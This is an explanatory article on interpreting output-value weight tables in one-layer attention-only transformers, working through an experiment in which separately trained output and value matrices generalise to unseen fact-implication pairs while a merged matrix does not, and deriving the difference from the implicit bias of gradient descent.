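# Reading the output-value weights of one-layer attention models

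## How a one-layer attention model turns its weights into predictions

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Its attention layers carry information from earlier words in a text to the point where the network predicts the next one. Each layer contains weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Some weights determine how much each earlier word counts, and others, the output-value weights, determine how a word that counts affects the prediction. In a transformer with a single attention layer and little else, a researcher can multiply out the output-value weights into a table with a column for every possible input word and a row for every possible output word. Each entry is the amount by which that input word raises or lowers the output word's score.

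Models this small have no practical use, but researchers train them because they can follow the whole computation on paper, which nobody can do with a large model. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, and much of it builds on the framework in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The table is mainly useful for working out whether a trained model can answer a combination of inputs that was missing from its training data or has only memorised the combinations that were there.

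### From text to scores

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as "a word or word-part". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 in the models Elhage and colleagues describe.

Networks compute with lists of numbers, so the model first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. A token can be represented as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this vector picks out the token's embedding. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing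 by the sum of the exponentials.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The margin is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a wrong one. If the margin is positive against every wrong token, the correct token is the most probable. Training changes the weights in many small steps (gradient descent) to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. As the margins grow, the loss approaches zero.

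### What an attention head does

An attention head is the unit that moves information between positions. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes attention as essentially a weighted sum of context vectors, with complications in how the weights are computed and what is summed. The head has four matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each available position into a key. The dot product of the query and each key gives a score for that key's position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The value matrix turns each token's vector into a value. The head sums these values, weighted by the attention pattern, and the output matrix maps the sum back to the width of the rest of the network. In the original transformer, that width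 was 512 and each value had 64 numbers.

The four matrices work in two pairs, and each pair matters only through its product. The query-key matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix determines how an attended token affects the output. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable, and Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) start from the same division in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*.

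A one-layer model passes text through a single attention layer, which may have one or more heads. An attention-only model lacks the feedforward layers that alternate with attention layers in ordinary transformers such as GPT-3, which has 96 of each. Elhage and colleagues also leave out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Leaving out biases doesn't limit what the model can compute, because they can be folded into the weights. Layer normalisation can be folded in too, except for a scale factor that varies with the input.

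Many theoretical papers simplify the model further by using linear attention, which drops the softmax inside the head and takes the raw query-key scores as the attention weights. These weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The model still uses a softmax to turn logits into probabilities.

### The scoring formula

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, study a model with one linear attention head and a very plain task. Each prompt has three tokens: a subject such as a person's name, a relation such as "lives in", and an end marker. The model has to produce the answer. Vectors in the model are as wide as the vocabulary, and every token simply is its one-hot vector, so there are no embeddings to learn. With X for the prompt (one row per token), x_T for the end marker, W_KQ for the query-key matrix and W for the output-value matrix, the logits are

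W Xᵀ X W_KQ x_T

It is easiest to work from the right. Since x_T is one-hot, W_KQ x_T is a single column of the query-key matrix, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by X keeps the scores of the tokens in the prompt. Multiplying by Xᵀ puts each of those scores back in its token's place in a vector as long as the vocabulary. So the vector that reaches W is zero except at the prompt's own tokens, where it holds their attention weights, and W turns it into a weighted sum of its own columns. For an answer a,

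logit(a) = Σ α(token) × W(a, token), summed over the tokens in the prompt

where α is the attention weight. Huang and colleagues then hold the attention fixed and give subject and relation the same weight. Setting that weight to one leaves

logit(a) = W(a, subject) + W(a, relation)

The end marker occurs in every prompt and would add the same amount to a given answer each time, so they leave it out.

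Learned embeddings change the ingredients of the table but not the sum. A token now enters as its embedding, passes through the value and output matrices, and meets the unembedding at the end. Because nothing nonlinear stands between these steps, they collapse into one matrix:

output-value table = unembedding × output × value × embedding

This product is again a table with one column per input token and one row per output token. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis of trained heads on it. A standard architecture adds two further terms. If there are several heads, each has its own table and attention pattern, and their contributions add. The current token's embedding also bypasses the attention layer and goes straight to the unembedding, which adds a term, unembedding × embedding, that depends on the current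 token alone. Elhage and colleagues derive the whole expression by multiplying out the model's layers, which turns a product of layers into a sum of paths from input to output. For their vocabulary, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is one reason so much of the detailed work uses invented tasks with a few dozen tokens.

### What the table leaves out

The table shows how a token affects the logits when a head attends to it, but not how much attention the head gives it. Even a large entry has no effect in a prompt where the head gives that token no attention. Elhage and colleagues justify reading the table separately from the attention patterns with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The table is exact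 for the second run, but only because the attention patterns are already given.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that one-layer softmax models can reach a similarly low loss with different attention patterns. They trained models on four classes of sequence. Each class had ten context tokens of its own, and all four shared another ten. Every model reached a loss of 0.001 or less. Some put most of their attention on the tokens that identified the class, while others made many of their correct predictions with little attention on them. This is possible because a logit depends on the product of attention weight and table entry, so a small weight on a large entry can contribute as much as a large weight on a small one. In another experiment, they set the attention by hand and trained only the output-value weights. They concede that nobody would train a real model this way, but use the setup as a diagnostic.

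### Why a pair has no entry of its own

When attention is fixed, the tokens' effects on the prediction add together, so the table has a column for the subject and a column for the relation but none for the pair. The model gets a pair right only if the sum of those two columns happens to give the right answer.

In an invented example, Ana lives in Paris and speaks French, and Ben lives in Tokyo and speaks Japanese. Each token in a two-token prompt has attention weight one.

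| | Ana | Ben | lives in | speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Japanese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For "Ana lives in", the first and third columns sum to 3 for Paris, 2 for Tokyo, 1 for French and 0 for Japanese, so the model predicts Paris. For "Ben speaks", the sums are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the same order, so it predicts Japanese. The relation columns determine whether the answer is a city or a language, and the subject columns determine which one.

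If the training data never included "Ben speaks", we could change one entry, the 1 where Ben's column meets Japanese, to 0 and still get all three training prompts right. "Ben lives in" would still give Tokyo with a margin of 1, and Ana's prompts do not involve Ben's column. But "Ben speaks" would now give French and Japanese 2 points each. Multiplying every entry by a large number does not break this tie, but it drives the training loss of both tables towards zero, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their training loss.

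The entries that differ are in a block, a part of the table that pairs a group of input tokens with a group of output tokens. Huang and colleagues call the first of two linked answers about a subject the fact (here the city) and the second the implication (here the language). The test-implication block pairs subjects whose implication was absent from training with the implication answers. In the example, it contains only the two language entries in Ben's column, which are 0 and 1 in the first version and both 0 in the second.

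Comparing the columns of different subjects is safer than interpreting a single entry. Every prompt here has exactly one subject and one relation, so adding 5 to the French entry of both subjects and subtracting 5 from the French entry of both relations would change no prediction. Elhage and colleagues also point out that in a model with several heads, an entry may be zero merely because another head already has the same effect.

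Some tasks defeat every possible table. Suppose Ana works mornings on weekdays and evenings at weekends, and Ben does the reverse. Write D for a token's "morning" entry minus its "evening" entry. The two morning prompts require D(Ana) + D(weekdays) and D(Ben) + D(weekends) to be positive, and the two evening prompts require D(Ana) + D(weekends) and D(Ben) + D(weekdays) to be negative. Yet both pairs of sums have the same total, which cannot be positive and negative at once. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, make the general point about linear readouts of one-hot inputs. Such a readout can only add up one value per component, and on tasks without that additive form it cannot fit even the training data. Learning the attention does not help in the model of Huang and colleagues, where a token's weight depends only on that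 token and the ever-present end marker. (With softmax attention the tokens compete for a fixed total, and the sum is no longer so simple.)

### Same training score, different behaviour

Real networks can also behave alike on familiar inputs and differently on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string had either both equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and correct nesting, or neither, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, the models fell into clusters. Some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first symbol.

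Attention patterns on familiar strings were enough to predict which rule most models would follow. But when the researchers disabled the heads involved, they found that some worked against the rule their presence predicted. An internal pattern can therefore predict how a model generalises without being the cause. This is less of a problem in one-layer linear models, because the table and the attention weights make up the entire computation.

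Which table training arrives at may depend on whether it adjusts the output and value matrices separately or adjusts their product directly as a single matrix. Separate-matrix models do the first, as ordinary transformers do. Merged-matrix models do the second, which is a common simplification in theoretical work. Huang and colleagues call the two kinds of model "factorized" and "non-factorized"; Vashisht and Ramaswamy call the second kind "collapsed".

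A model with separate output and value matrices can express exactly the same functions as one with a single merged matrix if the inner dimension, the width of the value vectors, is large enough. Multiplying the separate matrices gives a merged matrix that produces identical logits. To split a merged matrix W into separate ones, Huang and colleagues use the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values. They set the output matrix to UΣ^½ and the value matrix to VΣ^½, filling any spare inner dimensions with zeros. The output matrix times the transpose of the value matrix is then W. This works whenever the inner dimension is at least the rank of W, the number of linearly independent rows it has, so an inner dimension as large as the model's full width is always sufficient.

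With a smaller inner dimension the equivalence can fail, as the invented table shows. In its first version, the Japanese row equals the French row minus the Paris row plus the Tokyo row, so the rank is 3. Setting Ben's Japanese entry to zero breaks that relationship and raises the rank to 4. A separate-matrix model with an inner dimension of 3 could therefore represent the first version, which gets Ben's language right, but not the second, which produces a tie. Heads in ordinary transformers also have a small inner dimension. Elhage and colleagues mostly used twelve heads of width 64 in models of width 768, so no head's table in those models could have a rank above 64.

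If the inner dimension is large enough, any difference between a model with separate output and value matrices and one with a single merged matrix has to come from training. Vashisht and Ramaswamy use the chain rule to show that the gradient for each separate matrix contains the other matrix as a factor. Each matrix's update therefore depends on how far the other has grown, whereas a merged matrix follows the plain gradient of the loss. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) reports a similar contrast for the query-key matrix: when the target had low rank, training two factors gave lower test error than training their product directly. For the output-value matrix, Huang and colleagues found that both kinds of model fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices answered the unseen pairs.

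## A controlled experiment with separate and merged matrices

Huang and colleagues presented the experiment behind this result at NeurIPS in 2025. They trained two one-layer models on the same synthetic data, with the same loss and for the same number of steps. The only difference was that one model had separate output and value matrices, while the other had a single merged matrix.

### The task and the data split

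Every subject in the task has one fact, from b₁ to bₙ, and one implication, from c₁ to cₙ. A one-to-one rule links the two, so any subject with fact bᵢ also has implication cᵢ. All of these are bare symbols, so the model gets no help from spelling or meaning. It helps to think of the facts as cities and the implications as languages, with everyone in city 7 speaking language 7. Several subjects share each city. Otherwise the model could not do the task, because its only evidence that city 7 goes with language 7 is a subject for whom it has seen both.

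Each city has some training subjects and some test subjects. The training data includes the city of every subject but the language of only the training subjects. The model must then predict the languages of the test subjects, who appeared many times during training but only in prompts about where they live.

Each prompt consists of a subject, a relation and an end marker, as described earlier. When the model has to give a test subject's language, the prompt contains neither the subject's city nor the rule that links cities to languages, so whatever connects the subject to the language must already be in the weights. Huang and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, which means answering from a link between trained pieces of knowledge when neither the link nor the answer is in the prompt.

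The training data do not determine the test answers, since they are consistent with every test subject in Paris speaking Japanese. The test counts an answer as correct if it follows the rule, so it measures whether a model extends a pattern from subjects with both facts in the training data to subjects with only the first. If the link between the two facts were accidental, the same behaviour would produce false statements. This is the "hallucination" in the paper's title and the subject of its tests on large language models.

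### The two models

The main run has 80 subjects and 20 fact-implication pairs. Each pair has four subjects, only one of whom is a training subject. There are 100 training prompts (80 about cities and 20 about languages) and 60 test prompts, so only one person in the training data links each city to its language.

The vocabulary has 123 tokens: the subjects, 40 answers, two relations and the end marker. Each token is a one-hot vector of width 128. Both models have one head with linear attention, no feedforward layer and a single merged query-key matrix, so the comparison concerns only the output-value weights. The final softmax runs over only the 40 answers, so the models don't have to learn that "speaks" is never an answer. Huang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0005.

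The inner dimension of the separate-matrix model is also 128, so the two models are equally expressive. But the separate-matrix model has more trainable parameters, with 32,768 in its output and value matrices compared to 16,384 in the merged matrix.

Both models reached negligible training loss, but only the separate-matrix model also reached negligible test loss. The merged-matrix model's weights gave all 20 languages the same score on the test examples, so its test loss could not fall below the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, which is the loss from dividing all the probability equally among the languages.

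### The table, block by block

The part of the output-value table that matters for the task has 40 rows, one for each answer, and 82 columns, one for each subject and each relation. Huang and colleagues list one subject from each of the 20 cities, then a second subject from each city, and so on. The first 20 columns are the training subjects, and the next 60 are the test subjects. The cities and languages in the rows follow the same order, so each group of 20 subjects forms one square block with the cities and another with the languages, with each subject's own city or language on the diagonal. If a model has linked subjects to their answers, these diagonals are visible in the table.

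| | Training subjects | Test subjects | "lives in" | "speaks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | diagonal in both models | diagonal in both models | raises all cities | lowers all cities |
| Languages | diagonal in both models | diagonal in the separate-matrix model, zero in the merged-matrix model | lowers all languages | raises all languages |

Three of the four subject blocks have to contain a diagonal, because the training prompts cover them. A model can predict where the 80 people live only if each person's column favours the right city, and what the 20 training subjects speak only if their columns favour the right language. The relation columns separate cities from languages, as in the earlier invented example. They treat all cities alike and all languages alike, because each has the same number of subjects.

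The remaining subject block, which pairs test subjects with languages, is the test-implication block. The training data never includes a test subject's language, so none of these entries is part of a correct answer during training. The block is zero in the merged-matrix model, but in the separate-matrix model it has much the same pattern as the block for the training subjects.

A zero block rules out a correct answer however the head distributes its attention. The score of a language in a test prompt has three parts, from the subject, from "speaks" and from the end marker. The subject's part is zero for every language, and the other two are the same for every language, so all languages get the same score. More attention to the subject would only multiply zero by a larger number. The result therefore also applies to the trained models, which had learned their own attention weights, unlike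 the simplified version in the scoring formula.

### A small case worked by hand

Huang and colleagues also give a version small enough to check by hand. It has three pairs and 12 subjects, four to a pair, and this time three of the four are training subjects. The numbers are solutions to two optimisation problems, not values from a trained network. These problems describe the proportions the table's entries tend towards as training makes them larger, and the researchers solved them with CVXPY, an optimisation package. The patterns match those in the trained models.

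Suppose the pairs are Paris and French, Tokyo and Japanese, and Berlin and German. Ana is a training subject from Paris, so the training data include both her city and her language. Carla is the test subject from Paris, whose language is missing from the training data. The columns for Ana, Carla, and the relations are as follows.

| | Ana (both models) | Carla (separate matrices) | Carla (merged matrix) | lives in | speaks |
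|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Tokyo | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Berlin | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| French | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Japanese | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| German | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Carla's column is identical to Ana's in the separate-matrix solution. In the merged-matrix solution, only the top half of Carla's column matches Ana's, and the bottom half is blank.

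Both tables give the right answers on the training prompts. For "Ana speaks", French scores 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17. Its nearest rivals are Japanese and German, at −1/3 + 1/2, and Paris, at 2/3 − 1/2. All three score about 0.17, so French leads by 1. For "Carla lives in", Paris scores about 1.17 in both tables and also leads by 1. The blank half of the merged column doesn't reduce this margin, because "lives in" already lowers the score of every language.

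The tables part ways on the prompt that was missing from training, "Carla speaks".

| | Separate matrices | Merged matrix |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| Japanese, German | 0.17 each | 0.5 each |
| Paris | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Tokyo, Berlin | −0.83 each | −0.83 each |

In the separate-matrix table, French leads by 1, the same margin as on the training prompts. In the merged-matrix table, the three languages tie and all score above every city, so the scores favor the right kind of answer but don't distinguish between the languages.

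More training does not help the merged table. As training continues, the entries grow while their proportions stay roughly fixed, so we can imitate further training by multiplying both tables by 10. The separate-matrix model then gives French a probability of about 0.9999. The merged-matrix model gives each of the three languages about 0.33, and its loss on the prompt approaches the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, as the entries grow.

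The small case is easier for the test subjects than the main run because three quarters of its subjects display the link, compared with only one quarter in the main run. For the main run's split, Huang and colleagues' derived solution has a test-implication block with entries about 0.58 times the size of those for the training subjects. The smallest margin on a test prompt also falls to 0.58, while the training prompts keep a margin of 1. The test margin still grows without limit as the weights grow, so the test loss still goes to zero, but later. If we multiply that table by 10, the loss is about 0.001 on a training subject's language and about 0.06 on a test subject's.

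### The table as an arrangement of vectors

The separate-matrix solution also has a simple geometric form. Huang and colleagues split the small table into an output and a value matrix with the singular value decomposition and dropped every direction with a singular value below 0.00001. Three directions remained. Each subject and relation then has a value vector with three coordinates, each answer has an output vector with three coordinates, and the logit of an answer is the dot product

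logit(a) = (subject vector + relation vector) · answer vector

If we treat two of the three coordinates as horizontal and the third as height, all the subject vectors lie in the horizontal plane. The two relation vectors are perpendicular to it, with "speaks" pointing up, say, and "lives in" pointing down. The four subjects from each city have identical columns in the table, so they share one vector, and the three distinct vectors are 120 degrees apart. The answer vectors for French and Paris tilt away from the same line in the plane, French upward and Paris downward.

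To answer "Carla speaks", the model adds Carla's vector to the upward vector for "speaks", and the sum points towards French. Across the subjects and relations, the cosine similarity between such a sum and the correct answer vector is above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For the entries in the table above, it is 0.91. The correct answer only has to score higher than the others, so the match does not have to be perfect.

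This arrangement makes it easier to see how Carla becomes linked to a language. The prompts about where she lives put her vector on the line for Paris, and the prompts about Ana and the other training subjects put French on the same line. The dot product between Carla and French is therefore large, even though no prompt pairs them. The merged-matrix solution needs five dimensions instead of three, because Carla's column has to differ from Ana's.

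No step in this process retrieves Carla's city and then looks up its language. Huang and colleagues point out that transformers normally need at least two attention layers for multi-step reasoning, and that their one-layer model avoids this requirement with a shortcut. The shortcut works because the language depends on the subject through the city, so subjects from the same city can share a vector that serves both questions. If the prompt gave Carla a new city, as in "Carla has moved to Tokyo", a lookup would update her language, but nothing in this table would.

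Ana's and Carla's vectors overlap neatly in the small case, where training subjects outnumber test subjects. In the main run, where the block is fainter, training and test subjects have similar but not identical columns.

### How narrow the value vectors can be

Huang and colleagues also varied the inner dimension of the separate-matrix model, trying 3, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 with three training subjects per pair and everything else unchanged. The model generalised with inner dimensions as small as 4, but they do not claim success at 3.

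In the main comparison, the successful model had twice as many output-value parameters as the failed one, so its success might have come from extra capacity. In these runs, at a width of 4, the output and value matrices contain 1,024 parameters between them, a sixteenth as many as the merged matrix. The runs don't fully rule out the capacity explanation, because they used an easier split than the main comparison. But the small case shows that the merged-matrix solution has an empty test-implication block under that split too, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the separate-matrix model's success.

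Four dimensions suffice for 20 pairs because the model only needs a table that ranks the answers correctly. The solution to the optimisation problem for 20 pairs under this split has rank 20, so a model of width 4 can only hold a rougher version. If the 20 pairs were evenly spaced marks around a clock face, 18 degrees apart, with a third dimension for the relation, every subject would be closest to its own answer. Even a width of 3 would therefore be enough in principle. But the dot product with a neighbouring mark would be 95% as large as with the right one, so the model would need very large weights to give a confident answer. With a fourth dimension, the 20 directions can spread out over a sphere. That may be why 4 is the smallest width with reported success, though nobody has tested this explanation.

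The narrow models are weaker evidence about training than the model of width 128. For 20 pairs, the merged-matrix solution has rank 39, so a separate-matrix model with an inner dimension of 32 or less could not represent it, whatever solution training favours. The narrow models may generalise partly because of this limit. At width 128, the separate-matrix model can represent both solutions and still learns the one that generalises.

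### What the comparison can establish

Only the form of the matrices varied between the two models, which supports the conclusion that it caused the difference in results. For this task, training the output and value matrices separately fills the test-implication block, while training their product as a single matrix leaves it empty. Both models can represent either table, so the difference comes from training. According to the proofs, it arises because gradient descent keeps the table small by one measure when training two factors and by a different measure when training one matrix.

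Huang and colleagues report variation over random seeds for their tests on large language models, but not for the one-layer runs. They also trained the one-layer models with AdamW, while their proofs concern plain gradient descent. Neither is a strong reason to doubt the result, since the difference between the models is zero versus nonzero and the trained tables look like the predicted ones.

Mathematical studies of transformers often merge the output and value matrices for convenience, but here merging them changes the answer to the question under study. A theorist who analysed only the merged model would conclude that one attention layer cannot extend the rule to new subjects. That conclusion is wrong for the model with separate matrices, which is closer to a real transformer.

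How far the result generalizes beyond this task is much less certain, partly because of the choice of embeddings. In an ordinary transformer, training also adjusts the embedding and unembedding matrices that go into the table. Even with a merged output-value matrix, such a model would still build its table from several separately trained parts, so the merged model might no longer fail, but the experiment did not test this.

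The experiment also leaves out softmax attention. With softmax, each token's attention weight would depend on the other tokens in the prompt, so a subject could get more weight beside one relation than beside another. The sums in the small case would then need different weights for different prompts.

The link between facts and implications has no exceptions in this task, and every city has the same number of subjects. Real data is less regular. Some people in Paris do not speak French, and a training set might contain a hundred Parisians and two people from Reykjavik. The experiment does not show how many exceptions would blur the test-implication block, or whether the block would be fainter for rare pairs. The nearest evidence on noise is the query-key comparison in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, where the advantage of training two factors also held in a noisy case, across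 the range of sample sizes. When the target had very low rank, the number of examples needed was proportional to the width times the rank for the factored version, and to the width squared for the merged version. This gives some support to the idea that separate matrices learn simple structure from less data, but the task in that paper has no facts or implications.

Finally, both models have a single layer, and Huang and colleagues leave deeper models to future work. With a second attention layer or a feedforward layer, a model could first retrieve Carla's city and then use it to find her language. It could answer correctly even if the test-implication block of every head were empty, so an empty block would no longer prove that the model had only memorised its training data.

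## The mathematical explanation of the filled and the empty block

Both models fitted the training data, so the training loss alone cannot explain why one filled the test-implication block and the other left it empty. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach particular weights among the many that fit the data, even though the loss does not favor them. Their argument combines a general result about the direction in which weights grow with a calculation of the smallest table that fits the data. The two models end up with different tables because the size of a table is measured differently for each.

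### Why training drifts towards a maximum margin

The merged matrix with fixed attention is the easiest case. Every logit is then a sum of matrix entries, and every margin is a difference between two such sums. The main run has 100 training prompts with 39 wrong answers each, so there are 3,900 margins. The data are separable, meaning that some matrix makes all of these margins positive. Doubling such a matrix doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite matrix has the lowest loss. The weights keep growing as long as training continues, so the explanation concerns the proportions in which they grow.

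Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out these proportions for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Suppose for simplicity that the loss on an example with margin m is e⁻ᵐ. Each training step is a sum of pushes, one per example, each proportional to e⁻ᵐ. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first push is about 7 times as large as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, supply almost the whole step. In the end the weights are essentially a sum of pushes from the support vectors, and the starting weights no longer matter.

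Weights of this form solve a well-known problem, the hard-margin support vector machine:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

Scaling the weights scales the margins too, so finding the smallest weights with a margin of 1 is the same as finding the largest margin for weights of a given size. That is why the solution has the name "maximum-margin". Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps the weights are

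w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, and for the rest it grows far more slowly than log t. The starting point makes no difference to the direction, nor does the step size if it is small enough.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a growing norm and a slowly rotating direction. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance from the final direction usually falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. For example, a run of 20,000 steps would have to continue to 400 million. A trained table should therefore match the theoretical proportions only approximately.

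Soudry and colleagues saw signs of the same slow change in an image classifier. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while its validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Its validation loss meanwhile rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the classifier assign higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues rely on a more general theorem from Lyu and Li's *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). The theorem makes no exceptions for particular datasets, which is useful here because symmetric one-hot data are far from typical. It covers homogeneous models, in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. With fixed attention, that power is 1 for the merged matrix and 2 for the separate matrices, because each table entry is a sum of products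 of two weights when the matrices are separate.

The theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right. From then on, the margin relative to the size of the parameters tends to increase. Any direction in which the parameters settle satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

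These conditions describe a stationary point, where no small change of the parameters gives a first-order improvement without breaking a constraint. The θ in the formula stands for the parameters that training adjusts, which differ between the two models.

### How the same rule produces two norms

In the merged model, training adjusts the table entries directly. The sum of their squares is the table's squared Frobenius norm, so training favours the table with the smallest norm.

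In the separate-matrix model, the quantity to minimise is half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the output matrix W_O and the value matrix W_V. The constraints depend only on their product, W = W_O W_Vᵀ. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so we need to know how small the sum can be for a given W.

With single numbers the answer is simple. If w = ab, then ½(a² + b²) is at least |w|, and the two are equal when a and b have the same absolute value. Building w from two factors therefore costs |w| instead of w². For matrices, the singular values take the place of |w|, and their sum is the nuclear norm:

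‖W‖∗ = minimum of ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²) over all pairs with W_O W_Vᵀ = W

To see that some pair achieves this value, take the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and give each factor the square root of Σ, as in the equal-expressivity argument. Each factor then has a squared Frobenius norm equal to the sum of the singular values, and half the total is the nuclear norm. No other pair can do better, because

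‖W‖∗ = trace(UᵀW_O W_VᵀV) ≤ ‖W_O‖_F ‖W_V‖_F ≤ ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²)

The first inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot increase a Frobenius norm. The second follows from the inequality for single numbers again.

The main text of the paper by Huang and colleagues mistakenly squares the nuclear norm in the identity. Doubling W doubles the right-hand side but would quadruple the squared norm on the left. Their appendix proves the correct version, and the error has no consequences, because the same table minimizes both the nuclear norm and its square.

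The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. A matrix with singular values 2.2 and 0 has a smaller nuclear norm than one with singular values 1.5 and 1.5 (2.2 against 3), but a larger squared Frobenius norm (4.84 against 4.5). A small nuclear norm thus favours tables built from a few strong directions, while a small Frobenius norm does not.

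### The two solutions

Huang and colleagues solve both problems exactly by using the task's symmetry. Relabelling the pairs, or exchanging two training subjects who share a city, changes neither the constraints nor the norms. Both norms are convex, so the average of several optimal tables is also optimal. Averaging over all relabellings gives a table in which every square block has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, which reduces thousands of unknowns to twelve.

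Let n be the number of pairs, and let D be the n-by-n block with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. Both solutions then have the same form:

| | Each group of training subjects | Each group of test subjects | "lives in" | "speaks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | D | D | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Languages | D | g × D | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The only difference is g, the strength of the test-implication block. In the merged solution g is 0. In the separate-matrix solution it is

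g = min(1, √(m_train / m_test))

where m_train is the number of subjects per pair whose implication is in the training data, and m_test is the number whose implication is not. With three pairs and three training subjects out of four, the formulas give the entries of 2/3 and −1/3 in the small case worked by hand.

The smallest margin is also g on the test prompts, and 1 on the training prompts. In the separate-matrix solution, g is positive if at least one subject per pair has a trained implication, and it depends only on the ratio of training subjects to test subjects. If half the subjects are training subjects, g is 1. If one in five is, g is 0.5, and if one in a hundred is, g is about 0.1. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why models need so few examples to link two facts.

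However, a margin that is positive in the limit can still take a very long time to appear. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, margins grow roughly as log t, so a test margin of strength g needs about t^(1/g) steps to reach the size that the training margins reach in t steps. To match 1,000 steps of training-margin growth, a test margin with g = 0.577, the value in the main run, needs about 157,000 steps. With g = 0.1, it needs about 1,000^10, which is too many to run. The formula is therefore better evidence that the model can learn from a modest share of examples than that it can learn from a tiny one.

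### Why each norm picks a different table

The main run has 20 pairs, each with one training subject and three test subjects. We can compare the norms by keeping the rest of the table fixed and varying g.

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries. A block D with 20 rows contributes 19, so the table's five full-strength blocks, four for cities and one for languages, contribute 95. The two relation columns contain 80 entries of 1/2 or −1/2, which add 20, for a total of 115. The test-implication block consists of three more copies of D, and filling them at strength g adds 57g². Any nonzero g increases the norm, so the block stays empty in the merged model.

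For the nuclear norm we need the singular values. The relation columns contribute a single one, √20, or about 4.47. The rest of the table breaks up into 19 identical copies of a small matrix, one for each independent contrast between the 20 pairs. It has one column for each of the four subjects in a pair:

| | Training subject | Test subject | Test subject | Test subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
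| Language | 1 | g | g | g |

Call its two singular values σ₁ and σ₂. For g between 0 and 1,

(σ₁ + σ₂)² = (σ₁² + σ₂²) + 2σ₁σ₂ = (5 + 3g²) + 2√3(1 − g)

The first bracket is the sum of the squared entries. The last term depends on how much the two rows differ in direction, and is zero when they are identical. Filling the block slightly adds 3g² to the first bracket but subtracts about 3.46g from the last term. When g is small, g² is much smaller than g, so the sum of the singular values falls. This sum is lowest at g = 1/√3 (about 0.577), which agrees with the formula for m_train = 1 and m_test = 3.

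| Strength of the block | σ₁ + σ₂ in each copy | Nuclear norm of the table | Squared Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.909 | 59.7 | 115 |
| 0.577 | 2.732 | 56.4 | 134 |
| 1 | 2.828 | 58.2 | 172 |

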